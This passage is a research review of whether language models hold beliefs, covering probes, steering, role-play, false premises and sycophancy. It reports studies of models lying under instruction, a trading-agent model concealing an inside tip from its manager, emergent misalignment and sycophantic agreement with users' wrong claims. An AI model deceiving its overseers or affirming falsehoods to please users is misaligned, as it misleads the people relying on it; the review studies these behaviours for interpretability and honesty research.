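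Uniformity mainly helps researchers. A model that tracked the truth about cities along one direction and about numbers along another would still have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could read its beliefs on a topic without labelled examples from that topic. What counts as uniform also depends on the methods available. If researchers could predict the layer at which a model computes whether a complex sentence is true, they could follow the signal across layers with a single method.

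To test whether a model uses a truth representation, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Suppose a model is asked whether someone walking out into the rain should take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and it recommends the umbrella. If pushing its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" makes it recommend the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. In other cases the change is harder to predict, because behaviour depends on aims as well as beliefs. For example, accurate beliefs are equally useful to an honest speaker and a deceiver, who give opposite answers.

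### How models do on the four standards

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four standards. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, which counts towards use. Probes trained on varied data found consistent truth directions across subject areas, which counts towards uniformity. Coherence was only moderate. Results were most encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard consider the results compatible with some functionalist accounts, which hold that a state is a belief because of the role it plays.

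The results for uniformity and use may be weaker than they seem. A probe trained on many topics at once finds whichever direction works best across all of them, even if the model also has a separate direction for each topic. And steering can change a model's answers without changing what it treats as true.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) gives more specific evidence that models use such a signal. It studies retraction, in which a model withdraws an answer it has just given. Probes showed that models tended to represent the answers they kept as correct and the answers they retracted as incorrect, even when this was factually wrong. Steering towards "correct" suppressed retraction. Steering towards "incorrect" strongly promoted it, and also made models more likely to continue with information that could help verify the answer, such as the birthplace of the person they had named,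 instead of stopping. A general bias towards saying "no" would not obviously make models add such information. The signal guided the reply even when it was wrong, as a false belief would.

### Beliefs inferred from choices

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, studied only models' behavior, not their activations. They started from interpretationism, the view that a system has a belief if attributing that belief, along with suitable desires, predicts its actions well enough. They therefore asked whether a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict a model's replies to many different prompts.

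They used 500 cases in each of three areas. The model had to judge whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the hidden werewolf, or which of two groups in a social science experiment will have the higher average result. For every case, they put 16 prompts to the model separately. Three asked how likely the event was, and 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision that depended on it. If $z$ is the model's degree of belief, the chance that it says yes to decision $j$ is given by

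$$\mathrm{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\mathrm{logit}(z), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(z) = \log\frac{z}{1-z}.$$

The ratio of $\alpha_j$ to $\beta_j$ determines how high the degree of belief $z$ must be before the model is more likely than not to say yes, and $\beta_j$ determines how sharply the probability of a yes rises around that threshold. With $\alpha_j = 1.39$ and $\beta_j = 1$, the threshold is $z = 0.2$, and a model with $z = 0.25$ says yes 57% of the time. With $\alpha_j = 5.55$ and $\beta_j = 4$, the threshold is the same, but a model with $z = 0.25$ says yes 76% of the time.

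Twelve of the decisions came with explicit rules, which described the same choice in three ways. The model might be instructed to act if the probability is above 20%, to treat a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, or to consider a bet that wins four points or loses one. Someone who puts the probability at 25% should say yes each time. The bet gains 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 points on average. If a win earned only two points, the bet would lose 0.25 points on average, and the same person should refuse.

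Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They estimated $z$ from a model's probability judgements and used it to predict the model's decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked about 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly. Using a second number alongside $z$ did not detectably improve the predictions. Predictions for these models also stayed accurate when the formula was fitted only to other subject areas or other ways of describing the choice. In the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other replies combined.

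Weaker models were less consistent. When the prompt described the choice as a bet, they often answered yes only at a higher degree of belief. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

This is good evidence that a capable model's statements and choices draw on the same estimate. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every prediction and still deny that the models believe anything. The experiment also doesn't show where in the model the estimate is represented. Because none of the tasks involved correcting anyone, it doesn't show whether the estimate guides the model's reply when a user asserts something false.

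A belief might belong to the model or only to a particular conversation with it. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case five times and took several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. The same model can therefore reach different beliefs in different conversations. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be within a conversation.

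### Asserting without believing

An actor playing Aristotle can say that the Sun orbits the Earth without believing it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B can also say things in character without believing them. The models played ten historical figures and five general types from past eras. For each character, the researchers wrote 120 falsehoods that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and another 120 on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

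A prompt alone made Llama take on the characters' identities in every test reply, but neither the prompt nor fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers had much effect on the truth-probe scores. Two other kinds of training changed the model more deeply. Character training taught it a character's voice and worldview more intensively. Training on bad medical advice is known to cause emergent misalignment, in which a model starts to behave harmfully on unrelated topics too.

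The researchers also made the trained models assert falsehoods and then challenged them with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Separately, they asked questions whose answers depended on the falsehoods. The table shows the results for Llama. On the probe's scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones.

| Training | Change in truth score | Stood by the falsehood | Reasoned from it |
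|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable because it uses different falsehoods. Its truth score covers claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible for them, while its percentages cover a wider set of topics.

Even light role-play slightly changed the model's internal truth scores. It lowered the scores of falsehoods that the character would have believed by less than it lowered those of other falsehoods. Training on in-character answers raised the scores of the falsehoods that the character would have believed by only 0.05, from about 0.38 to 0.43, compared with 0.86 for facts already accepted in the character's time. Since these falsehoods scored about 0.38 even before training, the probe was probably responding in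 part to how plausible they sound.

After the same light training, a falsehood's truth score helped predict whether the model would retract it. The model stood by about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below the average and about 27% of those one standard deviation above it. The correlation was only 0.21, but it links a truth signal directly to whether a model gives up a false claim. The models often retracted a claim while staying in character, so a retraction did not simply mean that the role-play had failed.

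The choice of layer also mattered. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on plain text and applied it to text in chat format. In Llama, it still separated true from false at layer 56, with an AUROC of 0.92, but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. Without this check, a researcher using the probe at those layers could have wrongly concluded that the chat format had erased the truth signal.

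Cases where a model is told to lie are harder to interpret. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge statements as an honest assistant, an ordinary assistant, or a dishonest one that must answer incorrectly. The dishonest role cut accuracy on simple affirmative statements from 97% to 10% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 98% to 16% for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Mistral-7B mostly did not follow the instruction, and its accuracy stayed at 92%. Under all three instructions, linear probes on Llama and Gemma could predict whether the model would answer "True" or "False".

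Long and colleagues suggest that the models keep the factual signal and reverse the answer in later layers, but their probes can't establish this. When a model lies successfully, its answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a truth probe with swapped labels would perform as well as a probe for the upcoming answer. The researchers also read the activations at the last token before the reply, where one would expect information about that answer.

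Long and colleagues also compared average SAE feature strengths. The honest and ordinary roles produced nearly the same pattern, while the dishonest role produced a clearly different one, especially in layers 10 to 16 of Llama. One feature at layer 16 was active almost only in the honest role. But these averages mix true and false statements, so the features may respond to the instruction, including words like "dishonest" and "incorrectly", rather than to whether a particular answer is false. The study did not test whether changing the features changes the answers.

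### Moore's paradox

Models also need some grasp of assertion to understand what people say. In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence could be true, since it can rain without the speaker knowing. The absurdity comes from asserting it, because asserting that it is raining presents the speaker as believing it. It isn't absurd for someone to merely read "It is raining" from a worksheet and then add that they don't believe it.

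Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 11 open models from three families and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on 200 sentences of this kind, attributed to a speaker called Robin. The models rated Moore's sentences as less sensible than ordinary ones but more sensible than contradictions, as people do. When Robin was reading the first half aloud, acceptance of Moore's sentences rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning on and 40 points with it off. The same change raised acceptance of ordinary sentences by only 6 and 15 points respectively, so most of the effect came from the difference between reading and asserting.

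The researchers then tested whether the models made these judgements by reasoning about Robin's beliefs. They described 12 situations and asked each model what Robin would say in them. Separately, they asked which situations she might be in if she said one of Moore's sentences. In one situation, Robin has seen evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but still believes that it isn't. Most models predicted that she would say it was unsafe, which suggests that they treat people as asserting what they believe even against the evidence. These models did not predict that she would say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is." Yet when given that sentence, many of them accepted the skywalk situation as one she might be in.

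Such mismatches became more common with reasoning switched on. With reasoning, models accepted 27% to 58% of the situations in which they had not expected the sentence, depending on the model family, compared with 2% to 34% without it. On some tests, the Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers.

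Despite the mismatch, accepting the skywalk situation isn't necessarily a mistake. On one account of assertion discussed in the study, good evidence entitles Robin to say that the skywalk is safe even though she can't make herself believe it. The study also concerns a fictional speaker's beliefs, so a model could correctly judge that Robin should believe what she asserts and still fail to reject a false claim itself.

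### When the probe and the answer disagree

If a probe indicates that a statement is false and the model affirms it, it is tempting to conclude that the model is lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this interpretation on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In their example, a model asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer gives "yes" a probability of 70%, while a probe gives that answer only a 10% chance of being correct. They distinguished three kinds of disagreement:

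| Name | Model's answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Confident and wrong | Unsure |
| "Deception" | Confident and wrong | Confident and right |
| Heterogeneity | More reliable on some questions | More reliable on others |

The Sting example belongs in the middle row. The quotation marks are in the original, because confident disagreement doesn't show that a model intends to mislead. Confident disagreement was common in only one of the three datasets, CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. In the other two, either the probe or the model was usually unsure when they disagreed. On science questions, GPT-J answered 84.1% correctly and the probe 88.6%, but a weighted average of the two reached 90.5%. The model's answers therefore contained information that the probe missed, which would be surprising if the probe simply revealed the model's beliefs.

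The comparison also favoured the probe because it had learned from labelled examples and the model had not. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, the model did better than the probe on two of the three datasets. Both models in the study were weak by today's standards, and the researchers used only one prompt format per experiment, so current models might show a different mix of disagreements.

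A model that favours the true answer can also give a false one by chance, because models usually pick each word at random according to its probability. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B on questions about records in the prompt, such as whether an equipment log contained more than five warnings. The usual sampling settings ruled out the false answer in most cases. Where it remained possible, about one in five sampled replies was false.

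Some gaps do look more like deception. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, the model played a trading system that had acted on an inside tip and had to report to a manager. It favoured concealing the tip more strongly when the manager didn't already know about it, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. This suggests that the chance to mislead the manager was part of the cause. But the effect depended heavily on wording, and shrank to 8 points for Gemma and 1 point for Qwen when the question was framed negatively.

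Shkolnikov mainly criticises attempts to discover what a model believed earlier in a conversation by asking it later. Some researchers also call this probing, although it involves no activations. Shkolnikov asked the two models to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a secret choice of its own. When asked later, the models still named a choice, and their answers were spread across the ten options. If the prompt had stated that the secret choice was number 8, they gave that answer about 99.9% of the probability. A later answer can therefore reflect what the model favours once asked, rather than a belief it held earlier.

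Shkolnikov doesn't deny that models have belief-like representations, and cites work by Burns and colleagues and by Mendozza and Søgaard as the kind of evidence that could reveal them. The criticism is also weaker for general knowledge, because a model has learned where Chicago is before any conversation starts. But the criticism could apply to activation probes if the prompt asks for a judgement, since asking changes the truth directions. The probe may then detect a judgement that the model would not have made during an ordinary task.

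## Does a model notice a false premise that it goes on to accept?

When someone asks how many people live in London, the capital of France, a model can give a number without mentioning the mistake. The reply doesn't show whether the model missed the false premise or noticed it and answered anyway. The fix depends on which happened, because a model that missed the error needs better knowledge or a reason to check, while one that noticed it only needs to act on information it already has.

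### Real questions with false premises

Wagner looked for signs of false premises in five instruction-tuned models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The main test used Reddit questions from the CREPE benchmark, whose annotators judged that about a quarter of them had false premises. Wagner took 500 questions with false premises and 500 without, had each model answer in a few words, and measured how well various signals separated the two groups.

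| Signal | AUROC, range over five models |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.49–0.58 |
| Classifier trained on two measures of confidence | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is correct | 0.54–0.58 |
| Asking whether it can answer correctly | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking whether the question has a false premise | 0.43–0.67 |
| Bag-of-words classifier | 0.59 |
| Logistic probe | 0.69–0.73 |
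| Difference-of-means probe | 0.74–0.78 |
| Logistic probe trained on SelfAware | 0.65–0.70 |

Confidence was almost useless for detecting false premises, because the models answered questions with false premises as fluently as sound ones. It did help separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84 on SelfAware, a benchmark of answerable and unanswerable questions. In Gemma 2 2B, confidence on a standardised scale averaged 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong answers and −0.05 for answers to unanswerable questions, so the model was about as confident when it answered an unanswerable question as when it got an answerable one wrong. A probe for answerability averaged 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90 on the same three groups, which separates unanswerable questions from the rest but barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

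Models differ widely in how often they accept a false premise. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on users' own devices and found that it confidently answered 69% of 110 questions with false premises. A comparable Gemma model did so for 26% and a Llama model for 13%. The on-device model declined less than 1% of sound questions.

The probes score much higher on SelfAware, at 0.97 to 0.99, but a bag-of-words classifier scores 0.87 there, which suggests that much of their success comes from the questions' wording. Many of SelfAware's unanswerable questions are philosophical or subjective, so a classifier could do well by learning that questions on topics such as the meaning of life tend to have no answer.

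Some of the signal remains when the vocabulary changes. Probes trained on SelfAware still scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE. In Gemma 2 2B, the SelfAware probe also separated questions about real countries from questions about invented ones, with an AUROC of 0.76. The model's confidence separated them better, with an AUROC of 0.90, because the model was less confident about unfamiliar names. Confidence seems to fail mainly when the names are familiar and the model can easily produce an answer.

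The table makes the advantage of probing over asking look larger than it is. The probes trained on CREPE learned from hundreds of labelled CREPE questions, whereas the models had no examples when Wagner asked them about the premise. The SelfAware probes also saw no CREPE labels, and in four of the five models they did about as well as asking (0.65 to 0.70, against 0.64 to 0.67). The gap was large only in Qwen2.5-3B, which called nearly every question sound. The CREPE results are therefore good evidence that activations contain information missing from the model's confidence, but weaker evidence that they contain information the model can't report.

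An AUROC in the seventies is also a modest basis for screening questions. Wagner set a threshold meant to let through at most 15% of the questions with false premises. In the four models where this limit could be certified statistically, the threshold let through only 9% to 25% of the sound questions in the final test.

### Telling a model to check

Wagner next tested whether an instruction would get models to challenge false premises. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B answered 120 questions with false premises and 120 sound ones, none of which had been used to train the probe. With an ordinary prompt, neither model explicitly challenged any premise. In a second condition, Wagner told the models to point out any false assumption instead of answering. In a third, they received this instruction only for the 35% of questions that the probe scored as most suspicious, and in a fourth, only for a random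 35%.

| Model | When told to check | False premises challenged | Sound questions challenged | Share of challenges that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Always | 74% | 57% | 56% |
| | Random selection | 26% | 20% | 57% |
| | Probe's selection | 42% | 14% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Always | 76% | 78% | 49% |
| | Random selection | 27% | 27% | 50% |
| | Probe's selection | 41% | 16% | 72% |

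The last column can be calculated from the other two because the two groups were the same size. Wagner says precision triples, but at these rates precision in Llama rises from 56% to 75%. This is still better than random selection, but the probe's selection misses more than half of the false premises.

The wording of the instruction seems to set Qwen's default verdict, while the premise itself has little effect. When asked to say yes or no to whether a question had a false premise, Qwen gave sound questions an average soundness score of 0.93 and those with false premises 0.84. When told to point out false assumptions, it objected to 78% of the sound questions.

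A challenge can also be factually wrong, as when Llama denied that Neosporin is an antibiotic. In an automatic comparison, only 53% of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises matched the benchmark's corrections, though the comparison probably missed some good corrections that were worded differently.

*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) found the same trade-off in four benchmarks and several model families. Almost every method that caught more false premises also led models to reject more true ones. The researchers traced the problem to the fact-checking step. When asked to judge the premises of questions about cancer, Llama-3-8B rejected 97% of the false premises but accepted only 22% of the true ones.

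How much this matters depends on how common false premises are. Wang and colleagues read 100 questions from real chats and found that about 13% had one, though a sample that small gives only a rough estimate. At that rate, Wagner's figures for Llama would mean that only 16% of the model's challenges were justified when it always checked, and 31% when the probe chose whether to check. Just answering the question scored best overall in their comparison, but that ranking gives a missed falsehood the same weight as a needless correction, which may be wrong for medical advice.

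Wagner's experiment changed behaviour by using the probe to choose a prompt, without altering the activations. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) altered them directly in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*. They gave Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B a passage with each question and found a direction for whether the passage contained the answer. Adding it at full strength made the models decline 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also 95.2% of answerable ones. The direction clearly influences whether a model declines, but at that strength it hardly distinguishes unanswerable questions from answerable ones. It also did not carry over well to false premises, with F1 scores (which combine precision and the share of cases found) of 59% to 62% on CREPE, even after the team adjusted the threshold.

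### False claims inside routine tasks

Wagner's models never challenged a premise unprompted, so there was no variation in their behaviour for a probe to predict. Chen and colleagues studied a more useful case, in which a model corrects a claim in one prompt and accepts it in another. Even in its "isolated" form, each of their 300 claims is part of a short request. One request is for the key features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008. DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that the car reached customers in 2012. When the user also mentioned a literature review, asked for formal prose in LaTeX and told the model to stick to the outline, the model accepted the 2008 date.

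| Model | Corrected in isolation | Corrected in every task version | Suppression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3% | 50.7% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% | 19.3% |

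The suppression rate is the share of claims that the model corrected in isolation but fully accepted in at least one of up to ten task versions. A model that accepts a claim 4% of the time would accept it at least once in ten independent attempts about a third of the time. The acceptance rate in a single context is therefore a better guide to what one user would see. When Chen and colleagues used a single combined task context, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 4% of the claims and GPT-5.1 accepted 30%, with a range of 4% to 60% across six models.

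Some parts of the task affected acceptance much more than others. Background about the user, such as being a graduate student, raised it by only 0.4 percentage points on average. A length limit raised it by 8.9 points, and an instruction against extra commentary by 10.1. When explicitly told to state the claim as fact and leave out caveats, GPT-5.1 accepted 90% of the claims. When the prompt also told it to ignore safety guidelines and not to question the premise, acceptance fell to 38%, perhaps because the wording resembled an attack. A model that accepts the claim under the strongest of these prompts is doing what the user asked, so its failure to object is weak evidence about whether it noticed that the claim was false.

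### Does the model "know" in the meantime?

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models register the error and suppress the correction. Their internal evidence comes from 134 claims that Qwen3.5-9B corrected in isolation and accepted inside a task. They compared the two runs for each claim in four ways:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Activations at the words of the claim | Cosine similarity above 0.99 at every layer |
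| Surprise at the claim | Correlation of 0.96 for perplexity and 0.90 for entropy |
| Attention from the last token to the claim | About 0.6 times as much in early layers of the task run, 2 to 2.3 times as much in late layers |
| Activations at the last token | Similar in layers 3–7, clearly separate in layers 11–23, slightly closer again in layers 27–31 |

Perplexity measures how unexpected a piece of text is to the model. The researchers argue that Qwen must have detected the error in both runs, because the claim was equally unexpected to it each time. In their explanation, the task then draws early attention away from the claim, compliance is settled in the middle layers, and the later attention comes too late to change the outcome.

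A surprising claim isn't necessarily false. "Scotland's national animal is the unicorn" is true and would surprise many readers, while "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false and sounds natural. Marks and Tegmark had already found that truth and probability can be negatively correlated in sentences containing "not". The experiment has no matched true claims, so it can't show that the model's surprise is a response to falsity. A high correlation between perplexities in isolation and in a task also doesn't mean that the model is equally surprised in both. If three claims had perplexities of 20, 50 and 80 in isolation and 10, 25 and 40 in a task, the correlation would be 1 even though the perplexities had halved.

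A more basic problem is that Qwen processes text from left to right, so its activations at the claim can depend only on the claim and what comes before it. In Chen and colleagues' examples, the user's background comes before the claim, and the instructions about format, length and commentary come after it. Qwen therefore reaches the claim before the instructions that do most to suppress corrections, so its activations and surprise at the claim should be much the same in both runs, whether or not it has detected an error. The result makes it unlikely that background text garbles the claim, but background text hardly affected behaviour anyway.

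The other two measurements compare a short request with a longer one that ends in instructions. Some of the separation at the last token may simply reflect the presence of a task. The lower early attention could also result from the claim being further from the end of the longer prompt. The analysis corrects for prompt length but not for this distance.

For many of the claims, it is also unclear what would count as knowing that they are false. In 55 of the 134, the whole premise is invented, such as a merger between two companies that never merged. A model may have no stored fact that contradicts such a claim. It would then have to infer the error from not having encountered the event in training, which is more like failing to recognise a name than holding a belief about the event. Among the benchmark's seven types of error, Qwen accepted non-existent product versions most often (68%) and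 achievements credited to the wrong person least often (28%).

Qwen corrected all 134 claims in isolation, and this behaviour is the best evidence that it has the knowledge. It is not yet known whether the model uses that knowledge to judge the claim while carrying out the task.

### Two ways to bring corrections back

Chen and colleagues also tried two ways to restore the missing corrections. The first, Correction Direction Steering (CDS), is ordinary steering. Each time the model produces a token, CDS steers the last token at layer 11 along the average difference in activations between the isolated and task versions of 30 separate claims. The second, Dynamic Payload Amplification (DPA), needs no training pairs. It finds the stretch of the prompt that gains the most attention between early and late layers, which usually overlaps well with the false claim. It then averages the activations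 there and adds a scaled copy of that average to the last token at the final full-attention layer.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B, claims corrected | Qwen3.5-9B, exam score | Llama-3.1-8B, claims corrected | Llama-3.1-8B, exam score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 77.6% | 39.6% | 21.4% |
| Instruction to check facts | 20.5% | 78.9% | 38.1% | 20.6% |
| CDS | 58.2% | 61.0% | 53.7% | 34.0% |
| DPA | 32.8% | 86.7% | 50.0% | 28.8% |

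Qwen starts at zero because the researchers chose the 134 claims because Qwen had failed on them. Its figures also include replies that only express some doubt, while Llama's include only full corrections, so the two models' figures aren't directly comparable.

CDS corrected the most claims in Qwen but lowered its score by almost 17 points on a 233-question sample of the MMLU-Pro benchmark. DPA seems to improve scores in both models, but this is harder to believe because each score has a margin of error of roughly four to six points. The scoring also left out answers that hit the length limit, so a method that changes which answers run too long can change the score without improving the reasoning. In Llama, both methods made the text about twice as repetitive.

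In a trial on 20 claims, steering along the CDS direction produced corrections in 50% of cases, compared with 10% for a random direction, so the effect isn't just the result of disturbing the model. But subtracting task runs from isolated runs captures every difference between them, including the presence of instructions. Steering along this direction might therefore make Qwen give less weight to the user's instructions, which would allow it to comment on the claim without changing its judgement of the claim.

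Chen and colleagues did not test either method on tasks with true claims, so the gains could come partly from a general tendency to object, like the one Wagner's instruction produced.

### A true answer that the model doesn't give

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* examines a different kind of internal evidence, the right answer itself. The Italian model Minerva-7B made most of its errors when a prompt presupposed a falsehood. But these prompts asked for some further detail, such as the population of London, while the others asked for the disputed fact, and this difference may explain part of the effect. Presupposition alone doesn't mislead every model, since seven of the eight models in Chen's study corrected more than 90% of false claims that were already built into short requests.

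The study used a method related to the logit lens to convert Minerva's activations into scores for vocabulary words. In 25 of its 29 errors, the true name was among the ten highest-scoring words at some point between 61% and 94% of the way through the model. For example, "Paris" might score highly inside the model even though the reply accepted London as the capital of France. This signal is more specific than surprise, but the true name ranked first in only five of the 25 cases. A prompt that mentions the capital of France could also raise the score for "Paris" by association, even if the model does not represent the premise as false. For a question about the Mona Lisa, the method also found the names of other painters.

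The researchers then removed various directions from the activations in those 25 cases and let Minerva answer again.

| Direction removed | Replies changed | Replies corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The false name | 22 | 11 |
| The true name | 12 | 0 |
| A random direction | 7 | 0 |
| An unrelated word | 3 | 0 |
| A linear probe for false premises | 3 | 0 |

Two people judged the replies produced after removing either the false name's direction or a random one, without knowing which had been removed. Removing the false name's direction also made three replies worse. The controls are good, and they show that the false name was helping to prevent the right answer. However, the intervention may work simply by making the false name hard to write. In a check on 116 correct replies, removing the true name's direction eliminated that name from 99 of them, and one reply then attributed the Mona Lisa to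 an artist "named Italian painter". If the true name is the next most likely output, blocking the false one will often produce it, whether or not the model had noticed a contradiction.

The study overstates its evidence when it treats the probe's failure as proof that a signal can be readable without having a causal role. The probe was 77% accurate at layer 10, but the researchers removed its direction from layers 19 to 29, where it was only about 61% accurate. Also, if the direction did represent "this premise is false", removing it should make a correction less likely, so adding to it would have been a more natural way to look for corrections.

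### Which results decode, predict or change

| Evidence | Decodes a false premise? | Predicts rejection? | Changes rejection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner's probes | Moderately well | Untested | Only by choosing when to add an instruction |
| Lavi's directions | Weakly on CREPE | Untested | They change declining in general |
| Surprise in Qwen | Untested, without true claims | No, it was similar in both outcomes | Untested |
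| Middle-layer separation in Qwen | Untested | Only between two kinds of prompt | Steering restores corrections, with unknown effects on true claims |
| The true name in Minerva | It reveals the right answer, not a judgement of the premise | Untested | Removing the false name restores some answers |

The evidence in the middle column is the weakest. No study here shows that an internal signal separates the false premises a model rejects from those it accepts under the same kind of prompt. Chen's data could be used to test this. Qwen accepted 134 claims in a task, and corrected another 157 both in isolation and in every task version. If a signal measured only in the task versions separated these two groups, the difference between short and long prompts could not explain the result.

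### Does reasoning help?

A reasoning model has more opportunity to catch an error because it can write out relevant information before it replies. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested this on about 13,000 claims from health, science and general knowledge. The study put each claim into five queries, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence for the claim. The table shows how often models took the right position without and with reasoning (for GPT-5 Mini, with minimal and medium reasoning).

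| Model | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1% → 58.1% | 64.2% → 75.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7% → 67.2% | 76.8% → 69.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 59.7% → 66.3% | 80.0% → 77.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3% → 68.3% | 74.3% → 74.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6% → 73.2% | 70.4% → 82.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% → 73.7% | 87.2% → 86.2% |

Reasoning helped every model challenge more false claims, but 26% to 42% still went unchallenged, rising to 37% to 70% when the user demanded an article with evidence. The two Qwen models also made more mistakes on true claims, so some of their improvement looks like a shift towards disagreement. GPT-OSS improved on both true and false claims, so such a shift can't be the whole explanation. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

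A model's written reasoning can also show whether it notices a false claim that it accepts. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 cases in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B supported a false claim, and in 57% of them the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning. They don't report how often the models did so before rejecting a claim, so the doubt may not predict anything, and phrases of doubt can be a verbal habit in reasoning models. The 43% of cases in which the models selected supporting evidence, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts are more telling. If a model writes down a contrary fact and then omits it from the reply, it clearly had the information, but the 43% figure doesn't separate those cases from the rest.

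Reasoning can also make a model accept fewer true premises, even as it rejects more false ones. Wang and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to judge the premises of the cancer questions without looking anything up. Turning on reasoning raised its rejection of false premises from 93% to 98% but lowered its acceptance of true ones from 33% to 22%. On simpler premises built from a database of facts, acceptance of true premises fell only from 74% to 72%.

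## What decides between a stated falsehood and the model's own knowledge?

A model can answer a request without addressing the false premise in it. But when a user states a wrong opinion about the answer, or a document contains a wrong answer, the model has to give either that answer or the one it learned in training. Researchers know both answers in advance, so they can track the competition between them layer by layer.

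### How an opinion reaches the answer

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* uses multiple-choice questions from science, medicine and engineering. The researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly by itself and wrongly once the user named a wrong option. They compared three prompts, shown here with a simpler question about which country Chicago is in:

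| Prompt | Options | User's opinion | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (A) Canada, (D) United States | None | (D), United States |
| Opinion | (A) Canada, (D) United States | "I believe the answer is (A)" | (A), Canada |
| Label-swapped | (D) Canada, (A) United States | None | (A), United States |

The letter changes from D to A in both lower rows, but only the middle row involves an opinion. The label-swapped prompt therefore shows what happens inside the model when it picks a different letter without an opinion in the prompt.

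The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the plain prompt into each of the other two runs, one layer at a time. They measured how far the original letter recovered. Let $\Delta$ be the model's score for the plain run's letter minus its score for the new letter. The recovery at layer $\ell$ is

$$\bar\Delta(\ell) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(\ell) - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}},$$

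where "target" is the run that receives the patch. If D leads A by 4 in the plain run, trails by 2 with the opinion, and leads by 1 after patching, the recovery is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, patching the label-swapped run had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17. In the run with the opinion, recovery began around layer 12. The opinion had therefore reached the last token several layers before the model retrieved an answer. The logit lens supports this order, since the probabilities of all four answer letters stayed close to 25% until layer 16, with or without an opinion.

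Patching attention heads one at a time showed two groups. Heads from layer 17 onwards mattered in both comparisons, and their effects in one correlated closely with their effects in the other (0.85). A small set of earlier heads, which the researchers call opinion heads, mattered mainly when there was an opinion. These include the four heads mentioned earlier that, when patched, eliminated most of Llama's agreement.

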